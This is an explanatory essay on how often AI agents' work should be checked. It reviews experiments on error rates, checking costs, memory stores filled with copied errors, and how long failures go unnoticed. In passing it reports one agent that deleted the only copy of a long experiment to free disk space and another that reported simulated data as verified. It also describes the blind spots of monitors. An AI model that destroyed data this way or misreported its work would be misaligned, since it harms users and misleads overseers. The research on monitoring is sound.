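An accident can also set an upper limit on the inspection interval when the time between the error and the harm is known. The gauge at Buncefield stuck two hours and 32 minutes before the tank overflowed, so a check every four hours could easily have missed it. That limit depends on the tank's level when the gauge stuck and on the flow rates afterward, and a fuller tank or a faster flow would leave less time.

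It is much harder to infer from an accident that the interval was too long on average. Even a well-chosen interval allows some failures. If 1,000 valves each face one emergency every ten years, and each has a PFDavg of 0.01, an average of one valve a year will fail in an emergency. An investigator who examined only that valve might find that a test the week before would have revealed the fault. The same would be true of many failures under any schedule, and the finding would not show that extra tests were worth their cost or the mistakes they might introduce.

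The absence of accidents is also weak evidence that safety equipment works. If emergencies that require a valve occur at random, once in ten years on average, and the valve is stuck half of the time, there is still about a 60 per cent chance that it will not fail in an emergency over a decade.

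## Experiments on how often to check an agent's steps

A valve operator can rarely change a test interval as an experiment. Experimenting is much easier with an AI agent, because it can attempt hundreds of similar tasks under different checking schedules, and the experimenter can know every right answer in advance. Zhao and colleagues tested their rollback formula this way on GPT-6 Astra, a frontier reasoning model from OpenAI.

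### Chains of sixteen calculations

Each task was a chain of 16 calculations. At each step, the model multiplied the current number by one given constant, added a second, and kept the last 16 digits as the starting number for the next step. An error at any step therefore made all later results wrong.

Zhao and colleagues first estimated the error rate, ε, at 0.049, or about one wrong step in 20, using chains they kept out of the test. If errors were independent and the rate constant, 45 per cent of unchecked chains would end correctly. In a separate set of 100 chains, 51 did, a difference that chance could explain.

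The formula's forecasts were fixed before the test, in which an error-free program checked the model's work every k steps. If a check failed, the model redid the whole k-step segment.

| Steps between checks | Attempts per segment, forecast | Attempts per segment, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.051 | 1.049 |
| 4 | 1.222 | 1.208 |
| 16 | 2.230 | 2.083 |

The researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. Of the intervals they tested, those requiring the least total work were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula had predicted.

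A second test compared several policies on the same 100 new chains. They included making no checks, taking the most common of several answers to each step, checking single steps, rolling back whole segments, and a mixture of the last two. Each check counted as 0.874 steps, based on the number of tokens the model uses to make a yes-or-no judgement. Tokens are the fragments of text that providers count to measure a model's work. The aim was to find the policy that used the fewest tokens while failing on no more than 10 per cent of chains.

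A selection rule fixed beforehand led to a check every 4 steps. That policy failed on 1 chain in 100 and took 25.2 steps of work per chain, exactly as forecast, and no policy that took less work met the target. An unchecked chain takes 16 steps, so checks and repeated work added less than 60 per cent. Voting took far more work. In a small trial with 15 answers to each step, the model got all six chains right, but that takes 240 answers per chain.

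### How far the matches support the formula

With ε at 0.049, the formula gives these costs for a 16-step chain:

| Steps between checks | Check price 1 | Check price 4 | Check price 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 84 | 286 |
| 4 | 24 | 39 | 98 |
| 8 | 27 | 36 | 72 |
| 16 | 38 | 45 | 71 |

At a price of 16, the two longest intervals are nearly tied, at 71.7 and 71.5 before rounding. The match at this price is weak evidence, because the formula would have given 8 steps as the better interval if ε had been above 0.0494.

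The other two matches are also easier to achieve than they look. For any error rate between about 2.6 and 6.9 per cent, the cheapest interval in the table is 4 steps at a price of 1 and 8 steps at a price of 4. The price has no effect on the model's behaviour either, so all three matches depend on how fast the number of attempts grows with the length of a segment. Because the optimum is flat, operators lose little by choosing an interval near the best one, but this also makes the best interval a weak test of the theory, and the table of attempts is better evidence.

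The exact match in the comparison of policies has a different problem, which is that the simple formula gives 23.8 for a check every 4 steps at a price of 0.874, while the measured value is 25.2. The formula's value falls just outside the measurement's 95 per cent confidence interval of 24.1 to 26.4. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the gap directly. The most likely reason is that error rates vary between points in a chain. In their appendix, a statistical model that included this variation fit the failures much better than one with a single average rate.

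Variation in success rates between segments raises the cost because hard segments need many attempts. Suppose half of all segments always succeed and the other half succeed 64 per cent of the time. The average success rate is 82 per cent, the same as for four-step segments with a constant ε of 0.049. But the average number of attempts rises from 1.22 to 1.28, and the cost per chain from 23.8 to 25.0. A check that wrongly rejected about 5 per cent of correct segments would have a similar effect.

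The one failure is also unexplained, since an exact check with unlimited retries should never accept a wrong result. A limit on retries could explain it.

The experiment is weak evidence about work that is harder to check. For each segment, a program combined the steps into a single multiplication and addition, and Zhao and colleagues did not count this arithmetic among the resources used. A program that can do this can solve the whole task without the model, and few of the tasks agents do have such a shortcut.

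When the model itself judged single steps, it accepted natural mistakes and artificially corrupted answers at different rates. An experimenter who tests a model's judgement with planted errors may therefore wrongly estimate how many natural errors it will miss.

Zhao and colleagues also tried chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each answer feeds the next. When the model ran a check after every problem, all 70 test chains ended correctly, compared with 65 of 70 when it solved the whole chain in one go. However, the checked version also presented the problems one at a time, so the checks may not account for all of the improvement.

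### Whether the error rate is constant

Some evidence supports the assumption that errors occur independently and at a constant rate. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined long additions that each contained 15 carries of a difficult kind, and some models' mistakes fitted a process in which every such carry has the same independent chance of going wrong. However, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats independence as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It suggests that runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course.

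In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) studied 10,664 runs by nine models on tasks such as keeping account balances and following a chain of links. In long runs, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal takes this as a sign that the error rate rises. However, agents rarely recovered from an error, so if a step that starts from a wrong balance counts as wrong, accuracy would fall even if new errors arose at a constant rate.

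Success rates for whole tasks avoid this difficulty. At a constant error rate, the chance of completing 16 steps is the square of the chance of completing 8. On the link-following task, the model Qwen2.5-72B completed 8 steps in 87 per cent of trials, which implies 76 per cent for 16 steps, but the actual rate was 13 per cent. For DeepSeek-V3, the rate was 27 per cent instead of the implied 45. However, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 steps than at 4, which accumulating errors cannot explain, so some of these figures may be mostly noise.

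Newer models have superseded all nine, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks also do not follow from the stated average reliability of 0.61 per step. At that rate, about 2 per cent of eight-step tasks and almost no hundred-step tasks would succeed, whereas Mittal projects 42 per cent and 24 per cent.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated new errors from inherited ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and asked them to keep a running total as the words arrived. An update counted as correct if the model added the right amount, even to a wrong total. The accuracy of these updates still fell as the task went on.

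To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better, but were no better at handling errors in them. Asking models to verify their own answers solved only part of the problem. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

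The rollback formula still holds under self-conditioning, because the first error already means the whole segment must be redone, and further errors before the next check do no additional harm. But the rollback must also remove the wrong answers from the model's context, the text it works from, or they will make mistakes more likely on the next attempt. Sinha and colleagues found that removing history reduced self-conditioning, but in Mittal's experiments a shortened context made success fall faster as tasks grew longer, probably because it left out something the agent still needed.

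An error rate that rises before the first error would matter more, because it would change the best interval between checks. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured the rate of first errors directly. A small model, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record it had to advance a counter, add two numbers and report whether the record's code had appeared before. The rate of first errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 afterwards. Copying and addition showed no clear rise in errors, and the counter was right in all 8,000 steps across 20 runs.

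One agent can therefore have several error rates, and only some may rise. In Serval's experiment, the task contributed to the rise because a code could repeat one from 300 steps earlier only late in the run. The model also mistook new codes for old ones more often as the run went on, once in 3,860 opportunities before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. Under the square-root rule, a sixfold rise in the error rate means checking about 2.4 times as often. An operator could check for repeated codes that much more often and keep checking the arithmetic at the same interval.

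It is unclear whether error rates rise in this way in the newest models. On *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test in which models write code that simulates 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step tasks was about a fifth of its score on short ones. But scores for whole tasks fall with length even if the error rate is constant, so this drop doesn't show that the rate rises.

The differences between tasks are larger than any of these trends. GPT-5, an older model, could add over 2,100 numbers from Sinha and colleagues' dictionary in a single answer and be right at least 80 per cent of the time. If its error rate was constant, it made about one error in every 10,000 steps. At a check price of 0.874, the best interval would be about 92 steps, compared with 4 for GPT-6 Astra's chains of multiplication. An operator therefore has to estimate ε from the agent's own work.

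### What a check costs

The resources a check needs depend mainly on whether a program or a model does it. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, puts a check by code at microseconds and a judgement by a model at seconds, plus the tokens. At an ε of 0.049, checking after every step uses fewer resources overall than checking after every second step if a check needs less than about 11 per cent of the resources of a step. A check by existing code will usually fall well below that threshold.

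Writing a checker can take far longer than running it. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a system that writes a new checker for each task an agent has carried out on a computer. On Android phone tasks, one pass takes about 100 seconds, and about half of that is spent writing the checker. Reusing a checker across many tasks spreads out the time spent writing it, so frequent checks are most attractive in repetitive work.

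A model's judgement also creates work for the agent. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared ways of adding reviews by other models to command-line tasks:

| Review | Tasks solved | Total cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Four reviewers, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One reviewer, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

The reviews cost about $0.14 in both of the larger arrangements. The other $0.15 of the difference came from the agent's own work, because it continued and revised after every round. Collecting all the comments before revising was nearly as effective and cost a fifth less.

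Code can't answer some questions. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. Code used to decide materiality would pass any disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody would notice the violations it missed. Rhodes calls using code for such questions over-claiming. The opposite mistake, under-claiming, is to use a model to compare two dates.

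Rhodes found that models cannot reliably decide which kind of check a rule needs. Four models sorted 832 conditions from six sets of rules. They agreed on the clear cases but often disagreed on regulations. GPT-4o wrongly assigned to code only 1 per cent of the judgement questions in the regulations, but 71 per cent of those in the rules of a working credit agent. The 71 per cent figure rests on only 24 questions, but all four models shifted in the same direction. Even when all four agreed that code was enough, they were wrong about 17 per cent of the time on the credit agent's rules.

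One of those rules forbids the agent from recording a customer's consent unless the customer has given it. A program can read the consent field in a few microseconds, but the agent fills in that field, so the program can't detect a false entry by reading it.

### When more checks make the results worse

Model judges make mistakes, so more frequent checks also bring more false alarms. If a judge wrongly rejected 5 per cent of sound work at each of 16 checks, independently, it would stop 56 per cent of the runs that were going well. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge's scores at successive steps are not generally independent, so this calculation cannot be used to set the threshold for an alarm. To limit false alarms over the whole run rather than at each check, they take a sample of successful runs, note the most alarming score in each, and set the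 threshold high enough that only a chosen share of such runs would ever cross it.

Infrequent checks have a different weakness, because models are worse at judging long records. On the longest quarter of runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), their accuracy in locating the first error was 11 to 22 percentage points lower. The rollback formula assumes that a check is equally reliable at any interval, so it may give intervals that are too long when a model does the checking.

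*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) shows that checking too often can lower a coding agent's success rate. When triggered, its verifier samples alternatives to the agent's next action and chooses among them. One version solved 72.28 per cent of tasks when it intervened at 0.47 per cent of steps, which cost 2 per cent more than running the agent alone, but 67.16 per cent when it intervened at every step. Training had apparently made it better at identifying steps that needed attention than at choosing between actions, so it presumably replaced some good actions with worse ones at routine steps.

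A check can also disturb the agent if it adds text to the agent's context. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, although it had never failed without the text. Inserting a list of the codes already seen, which was meant to help, reduced errors in recognising them, but the counter still failed in all 20 runs. Similarly, full-stroke tests can wear out a valve. An operator can avoid some of this disturbance by running checks outside the agent's context and telling the agent only when a check finds a problem.

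Whether a check finds an error also depends on what it compares. In each of 20 runs, Serval added 10 to the count in the model's own record once, and the model carried on from the wrong number every time. Every later count was one higher than the last, so a check for consistency between those steps would have found nothing wrong. When Serval put the true count before each later message, the model returned to it within two steps.

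An operator can check an agent when there are signs of trouble instead of at fixed intervals. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, observe that failures on computer tasks concentrate at a few risky moments. An agent may repeat useless actions or take sensible-looking steps towards the wrong goal. In their system, two small monitors process the agent's recent reasoning and actions after every step. One hands control to a stronger model if the agent seems stuck, and the other has a stronger model check the work if the agent seems to have completed a stage. Wei and colleagues found this more effective and cheaper than checking at fixed intervals. But the monitors receive only the agent's own text, not the screen, so an error that doesn't show up in the text stays hidden at least until the agent seems to have finished a stage.

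## Experiments on errors in an agent's stored memory

An AI agent that works over days or weeks usually keeps notes outside the conversation and retrieves the ones that seem relevant to its current task. If it writes down a wrong delivery address, that note is a latent error until the agent retrieves it, just as a flipped bit does no harm until a program reads the word.

An agent's stored memory is only partly like computer memory. Check bits can reveal a flipped bit, but only evidence from outside the store can show that an intact note gives the wrong address. The agent may also copy that address into an order summary and a customer profile, and each copy then looks like further evidence that the address is right.

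### How copies of an error fill a store

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this copying in agents that could add records to their store but never delete them. The store began with ten records of one fact, such as the revenue of an invented company. Some gave the true figure, and the others gave a figure with one wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, a program picked eight records at random, a language model used them to answer a question about the fact, and the program added the answer to the store. Nobody attacked the store, so every later false record came from the model. A run counted as captured if more than half of the records were false at the end.

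The main measurement is the copy function, which is the probability that the model gives a false answer for each number of false records among the eight. For two of the five models, the results were:

| False records among the eight | Gemma 3 27B | Granite 4.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 5% | 13% |
| 4 | 3% | 27% |
| 6 | 10% | 59% |
| 7 | 93% | 86% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

The copy function has a threshold above which a rare error spreads. Suppose a small share f of the records in the store is false. A sample of eight then seldom contains more than one false record, and the share of samples that contain one is about 8f. If the model copies that record with probability g, the false share of new records is about 8fg. If g is above 1/8, this is more than f, so the false share of the store grows. For samples of k records, the threshold is 1/k.

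Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 36 real facts about capital cities, in 360 runs that began with one false record in ten. The threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 runs. This support is weaker than it seems, because they measured the copy probability in the same runs it was meant to predict. Also, only about 19 runs ended captured, so forecasting a fall every time would have been right in most cases too.

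Stores tend to end up either mostly true or almost entirely false, because the copy probability rises with the number of false records in the sample. With the figures for Gemma, if half of the store is false, only about 7 per cent of new records are false, so the false share falls. If 99 per cent of the store is false, just over 99 per cent of new records are false, and the share stays there. The false share can't reach 100 per cent, because the program never deletes the true records that were there at the start.

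Of 220 runs that began with 90 per cent of the stored records false, 39 ended with at most 31 per cent false (16 per cent on average) and 173 with at least 51 per cent false (95 per cent on average). Only eight ended in between. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a program that gave the false answer 30 per cent of the time, whatever it retrieved, 113 of 300 runs ended with between 35 and 50 per cent of records false.

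The final share of false records can depend on the model's first few answers. In two of Gemma's runs, which concerned different facts, seven of the first eight records were false. By the end, 7 per cent of records were false in the run where the model gave the true figure anyway, compared with 99 per cent in the run where it gave the false one.

A store can be captured even if most of its records start out true. Gemma's store ended captured in 10 of 20 runs that started with one false record in ten. However, tests with invented facts exaggerate the danger, because the model has no knowledge of its own to check the records against. When all eight records were false, the models always copied errors about invented facts, but they copied errors about real capitals in 71 per cent of cases for the capitals they knew least and 41 per cent for those they knew best. Larger models were also vulnerable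 to errors about invented facts. When nine records in ten started out false, Claude Sonnet 4.5's store ended captured in all 20 runs and GPT-4o's in 14 of 20, though newer models have superseded both.

### When verified records help most

An operator who has evidence from outside the store can add records that are known to be true. Chen and colleagues added 15 verified records to each run, starting from nine false records in ten, and varied only the timing. They ran five models on three facts under each schedule:

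| When the verified records arrived | Captured runs, out of 15 | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| In the first 15 steps | 3 | 0.20 |
| Evenly spaced | 5 | 0.33 |
| In the last 15 steps | 6 | 0.40 |
| Never (control) | 7 | 0.47 |

The differences are small, at one to four runs out of 15. Early records lowered the capture rate by 0.27, short of the threshold of 0.33 that the researchers had set in advance. The ranking of the schedules is more reliable than the size of the effect, because it held in larger experiments with 45, 75 or 120 verified records and 220 runs per schedule.

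The rates are a poor guide to how often capture happens. Stores that received no verified records ended captured in 79 per cent of runs on 44 other facts, compared with 47 per cent on the three original facts, which were evidently easy ones. This doesn't undermine the comparison of schedules, because each schedule used the same facts.

Early true records help more partly because the store is still small. Adding one true record to a store of 10 records, 9 of them false, lowers the false share from 90 to 82 per cent, while adding one to a store of 150, 135 of them false, lowers it only to 89.4 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, 15 early records dilute the errors almost three times as much as 15 evenly spaced ones and almost ten times as much as 15 late ones. Early records also change what the model reads, and therefore what it writes, for the rest of the run.

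The best schedule checks often at first and less often later, even though nothing about the model changes during the run. This contradicts the rule that checks should be evenly spaced when the error rate is constant. That rule is based on the assumption that an hour of undetected error does the same harm whenever it occurs. Here, an early false record can produce dozens of copies before the run ends, while one written at the last step produces none.

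The result applies less directly to stores that allow deletion. Adding a verified record supplies the truth but leaves false records in place, so it is not a complete check. An auditor who could find and delete every false record could restore the store at any time, but this would not undo actions the agent had already taken.

The experiment also leaves out errors that arrive later. A working agent learns new facts every week while old ones go out of date, so checking only in the first week would miss later errors. A more practical reading is that notes on each new subject need checking soon after the agent begins writing them, before copies accumulate, and less often afterwards.

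### Why agreement between notes is weak evidence

A natural defence is to let the agent save an answer only if it agrees with most of the records it has just retrieved. Chen and colleagues tested such a filter on five models. It helped or made no difference with all of them when one record in ten was false at the start, but did harm or failed to help when nine in ten were. In a further test with three models, the final share of false records averaged 73, 75 and 93 per cent without the filter, and above 99 per cent for all three with it.

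If only one of the original ten records is true, a sample of eight contains at least seven false ones. The filter then rejects every correct answer and accepts every copy of the error, so the number of true records cannot grow. Without the filter, a model that gave the right answer despite the false majority could gradually repair the store.

Majority voting works when the votes are independent. Copies of one error share a cause, so a hundred of them are no better evidence than the first. Chen and colleagues point out that their filter is very simple and that some real systems also filter by how recent a record is, what kind of content it has and whether it is likely to be true. The experiment does not show that those systems fail in the same way.

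Labelling records by origin did not reliably help either. When most of the stored records were false at the start, labels lowered contamination with only two of the five models.

Disagreement between answers is more useful. In stores where 90 per cent of the records were false, four models answered correctly 13 to 23 per cent of the time when asked a question once. When Chen and colleagues asked each question eight times, with a new sample of records each time, the answers conflicted for 63 to 75 per cent of the facts. A conflict shows where someone needs to look for outside evidence, but not which answer is right.

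This method also works best early. If only one record in 160 is true, a sample of eight includes it 5 per cent of the time, and even then the model will usually copy the seven false records. Based on the measured copy functions, the chance that eight questions produce the true answer at least once is then only about 3 to 6 per cent.

These results come from stores in which a program picks records at random. Most real systems rank records by their similarity to the question, which can greatly change the outcome. In a test with two models on ten facts each, ranking lowered the capture rate from 53 to 3 per cent when one record in ten was false at the start, and raised it from 93 to 100 per cent when nine in ten were. The ranking kept returning the same eight records, so the store was less likely to drift from its initial mix of true and false records.

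Ranking could also make the timing of verified records irrelevant. The true and false records differed only in the answer, which the question did not contain, so a standard keyword ranking scored them all equally and returned the eight oldest. A verified record added after those eight would never reach the model. An operator who adds a correction therefore needs to confirm that the agent can retrieve it.

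### Notes that outlive their evidence

*Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent two tools for managing its context. One saves the agent's plan and a list of "verified facts". The other clears everything from the context except the agent's instructions, the original task and the saved notes. The agent decides when to use them.

Clearing the context has advantages. On GAIA, a test that requires web research, the tools raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 from 60 to 65 per cent. The method also used about a sixth or a seventh as much input text as an ordinary agent. A reset removes any unsaved errors from the context, which may stop them from causing others.

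However, "verified" means only that the agent itself judged the fact to be confirmed. Zhu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 with the tools to generate 2,932 runs as training data, and 44 per cent of them reached a wrong answer. Some went wrong because a source was ambiguous or a search was incomplete, and an agent can save a false fact for the same reasons.

Suppose a web page gives a date as 1987 and the agent saves it as 1978. While the page is in the context, the agent can notice the mismatch. After a reset, only 1978 remains, and comparing the saved notes with each other will not reveal the mistake unless another note depends on the date. The agent would have to find the page again. Checking notes against their sources therefore takes the least work just before the reset. Similarly, a program running a long computation should verify its state just before saving a checkpoint.

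### Checking a note just before acting on it

Memory hardware can correct a word when a program reads it, and an agent can similarly check a note before acting on it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that the need for a check depends on the action as well as the note. In their example, an agent saved a delivery address 60 days ago. It can send routine printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending anything valuable, and should not send the parcel if it cannot.

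Their rule is to compare the expected costs of proceeding, checking and abstaining. Suppose that there is a 10 per cent chance that the address is out of date, a check costs 1 and is right 95 per cent of the time, and not sending the parcel costs 20. If the check confirms the address, the chance that it is wrong falls to 0.6 per cent. If the check contradicts it, the chance rises to 68 per cent. The expected costs are then:

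| Loss if the parcel goes to the wrong address | Send without checking | Check, then decide | Do not send | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 | Send |
| 500 | 50 | 6.3 | 20 | Check |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 21 | 20 | Do not send |

A check is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. The agent would send the cheapest parcel even after a warning, because a 68 per cent chance of losing 10 is better than paying 20 not to send it. It would not send the most expensive parcel even if the check confirmed the address, because the expected loss would still be 58. With these figures, checking is best when the possible loss is between 40 and 3,240.

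If the check were always right, there would be no upper limit, and checking would be worthwhile for any loss above 30. Alternatively, the agent could make a second check after the first confirms the address, and send the parcel only if both confirm it. If the two checks err independently, this reduces the expected cost for the most expensive parcel to about 8. The two checks are worth making together even though neither is worth making alone, so the system Wang and colleagues built looks two checks ahead when no single check seems worthwhile.

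The AMV-Guard system examines each action that would change something outside the agent. It lists the facts on which the action depends and estimates how likely each is to be wrong, using signs such as the fact's age and source. It then chooses the most valuable check, updates its estimates and decides again. If a check shows that a necessary fact is false, the agent has to make a new plan.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 640 cases in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. After the agent saved its notes, they changed some of the facts in the environment.

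| Policy | Average cost of checks | Harmful actions let through | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 66.7% | 68.2% |
| Check everything | 1.98 | 23.7% | 74.6% |
| Static policy with the same information as AMV-Guard | 1.84 | 0% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.22 | 0% | 73.9% |

AMV-Guard spent 33.9 per cent less on checks than the static policy without letting through more harmful actions. It also let the agent proceed in 44 per cent of cases instead of 39. Checking everything was less safe, probably because the test included facts that could not be verified and checks that gave wrong answers. In those cases, the agent needs a rule for when to abstain.

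The zero covers only the gate's own decisions. On a broader measure of harm, AMV-Guard scored 7.0 per cent and the static policy 6.8 per cent. The test was also unusually harsh, since two-thirds of the unchecked actions were harmful. The saving could be quite different where most notes are correct.

In a second test, the agent attempted 100 tasks in AppWorld, another simulated environment, once with correct notes and once with outdated ones. AMV-Guard's checking costs were 21.3 per cent lower, but it blocked slightly more safe actions and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks. The experiment tested only the decision rule, because each action had one combined fact to check and one way to check it.

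### What audits and checks at use each miss

A scheduled audit can find a false note before anyone relies on it, but it misses any error that arises after the audit and affects an action before the next one. Checking notes when they are used catches those errors.

Checking a note when the agent uses it also takes fewer checks than regular audits if the agent seldom uses most of its notes. If an agent has 1,000 notes and relies on 20 of them for important actions each month, checking at use takes 20 checks, while a monthly audit takes 1,000. Checking at use loses this advantage for a note that the agent uses several times between audits, unless the agent can rely on a recent check instead of repeating it.

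However, a check at use may come too late to stop an error from spreading. AMV-Guard examines actions with outside consequences, so an agent could copy a false note into ten others before AMV-Guard checks any of them. A false note can also prevent an action. If an agent's notes wrongly record that it has paid an invoice, it will not try to pay, and there will be no action to check. An audit that compares the notes with bank records would find the mistake.

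Both methods can miss failures in which the notes are correct but the agent uses them wrongly. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that fail to retrieve the right note because the user has reworded a question, or that retrieve an old address ahead of the new one. An audit will find nothing wrong with a current address that the agent fails to retrieve. A check at use can catch the old address by comparing it with the customer's current details. But if the agent fails to retrieve a note that a customer has cancelled an order, there may be nothing to trigger a check.

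Finding these failures requires testing the whole memory system, much as a proof test closes a valve instead of only inspecting it. Meng and colleagues copy an agent's memory, then change either the question or one stored fact and compare the agent's behaviour before and after. For example, rewording the question should not change the answer, but updating a stored address should. The method works even if the tester can see only the answers. An operator could run such tests on a schedule without changing the agent's real memory.

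An agent can also combine regular audits with checks at the time of use. In the delivery example, suppose that audits reduce the chance of a wrong address from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The loss at which a further check becomes worthwhile then rises from 40 to about 230. The agent can therefore send more parcels without checking and still confirm the address for the valuable ones.

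## How long errors go unnoticed in recorded agent runs

Errors in recordings of ordinary agent runs, unlike planted errors, have no known starting point, so someone has to read the record and decide where the work first went wrong. Several studies from 2026 have done this, but their figures for the delay can't be compared directly because they stop measuring at different events.

### From the first error to the first visible sign

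Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, a different group from the one that tested the rollback formula, collected 1,794 runs in which coding agents worked through a command line. The runs used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since superseded. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. A language model drafted labels for each failed run, and two people then read the whole run and settled every label. They marked three points:

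- the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure;
- lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course;
- the first observable sign that something was wrong.

The median failed run had 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first sign at about step 16, so the error typically existed for nine or ten steps before any sign of it appeared. The true delay is longer, because the median excludes the roughly 28 per cent of failed runs that never produced a sign.

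In one run, the agent tried at step 2 to move into its project folder. The command failed without printing a message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when Git, the program that stores versions of the files, returned an error because the folder was not a repository. Printing the current folder's path at step 3 would have revealed the mistake.

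Wang and colleagues report delays that are longer as a share of the run. They had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs from the Who&When collection, the first fault came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run. Many runs were short, so the median gap was only 5.5 steps, but the mean was 17.9 steps and the longest was 126.

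Their "symptom" is the moment when the system delivers its wrong answer or the run ends, even if the error became obvious earlier, so 0.67 is better read as an upper limit on the delay before the first visible sign. Some runs also ended by accident. In 16 of the 29 annotated runs by the Magentic-One system, the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had produced, usually because the model provider's content filter had blocked a request.

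Both studies place the decisive error in about the first quarter of the run. This is partly because failed runs tend to continue long after the error, which makes it look earlier as a share of the run. The exact step is also a matter of judgement. Who&When includes human labels for the decisive mistake, and Claude's choice was within one step of the label in 59 per cent of runs. Of the 88 runs, its choice was later than the label in 11 and earlier in 37, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption.

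### How quickly a check would have to come

The coding runs give some idea of how much the inspection interval could matter. Zhao, Li and colleagues found a median of one step between the decisive error and lock-in. Of the failed runs, 61 per cent left at least one step for recovery, 44 per cent at least three, and 20 per cent more than ten.

Suppose that a perfect check runs every k steps and that an error is equally likely to fall anywhere between two checks. These shares then imply the following:

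| Steps between checks | Errors found before lock-in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 50–55% |
| 10 | 29–47% |

The ranges reflect gaps in the published distribution. The table probably understates the value of later checks, because lock-in describes what the agents did without help. If a check at step 15 had alerted the agent that it was in the wrong folder, the agent could still have moved the files.

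Some errors go unnoticed until after the run ends. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The task passed its test, so no one would notice the loss until they wanted the experiment.

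Looking at the agent's latest step is unlikely to reveal this kind of error. In 84 per cent of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step was correct when judged by itself. Rahman and colleagues also estimate that in software engineering, a step was wrong 3 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40 per cent after a wrong one. At those rates, a streak of errors lasts fewer than two steps on average, although its consequences may last for the rest of the run. An audit therefore has to examine the accumulated state as well as the agent's latest action.

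### Evidence that nobody used

The information needed to find an error was often already in the record. Wang and colleagues looked for any observation or message that contradicted the error before the failure, and then for what the agents did with it:

| Contradicting evidence | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| None in the record | 27 |
| Present, but no agent received it | 1 |
| An agent received it and never mentioned it | 41 |
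| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |

Evidence of the fault was present in 72 per cent of the runs, and in 88 per cent of those an agent had the evidence but did not act on it. In one case, a verification agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs, the evidence was present when the fault arose, so an immediate audit could have found the fault from the record alone. In the 27 runs without evidence, an audit would have had to obtain some, for example by reopening a web page.

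The 88 per cent figure is probably higher than the rate at which agents ignore evidence in general, because Wang and colleagues included only failed runs. Runs in which the agent notices a contradiction and corrects itself are more likely to succeed, and so more likely to be left out.

Zhao, Li and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones. Signs of error appeared in 74 per cent of successful runs and 72 per cent of failed ones. Among the runs with such signs, the agent responded to at least one in 92 per cent of successful runs and 37 per cent of failed ones. The comparison somewhat favours successful runs, because the researchers counted only responses before lock-in. A successful run never locks in, so its agent had the whole run to respond, while in failed runs the first sign typically came after lock-in. Still, 71 per cent of successful runs included at least one error from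 which the agent recovered, so an error alone does not explain why a run fails.

An agent can also recover without recognising its own mistake if the environment exposes the problem. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76 per cent of cases but still solved the task 72 per cent of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19 per cent of their tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to tests, which catch errors the agent's reasoning missed and confirm that a repair works. They call the comparison directional because the samples are small, and the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

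### Why detection did not lead to repair

In 29 of the 95 failed multi-agent runs (31 per cent), an agent, tool or verifier flagged that something was wrong. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt. None fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it.

The sample contains no complete repairs, but few would be expected because it includes only failed runs. A complete repair would usually have saved the run, unless a separate fault then spoiled it. How the repairs failed is more informative. Magentic-One's lead agent tracks progress and can recognise when the team is going in circles and make a new plan. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in a different form.

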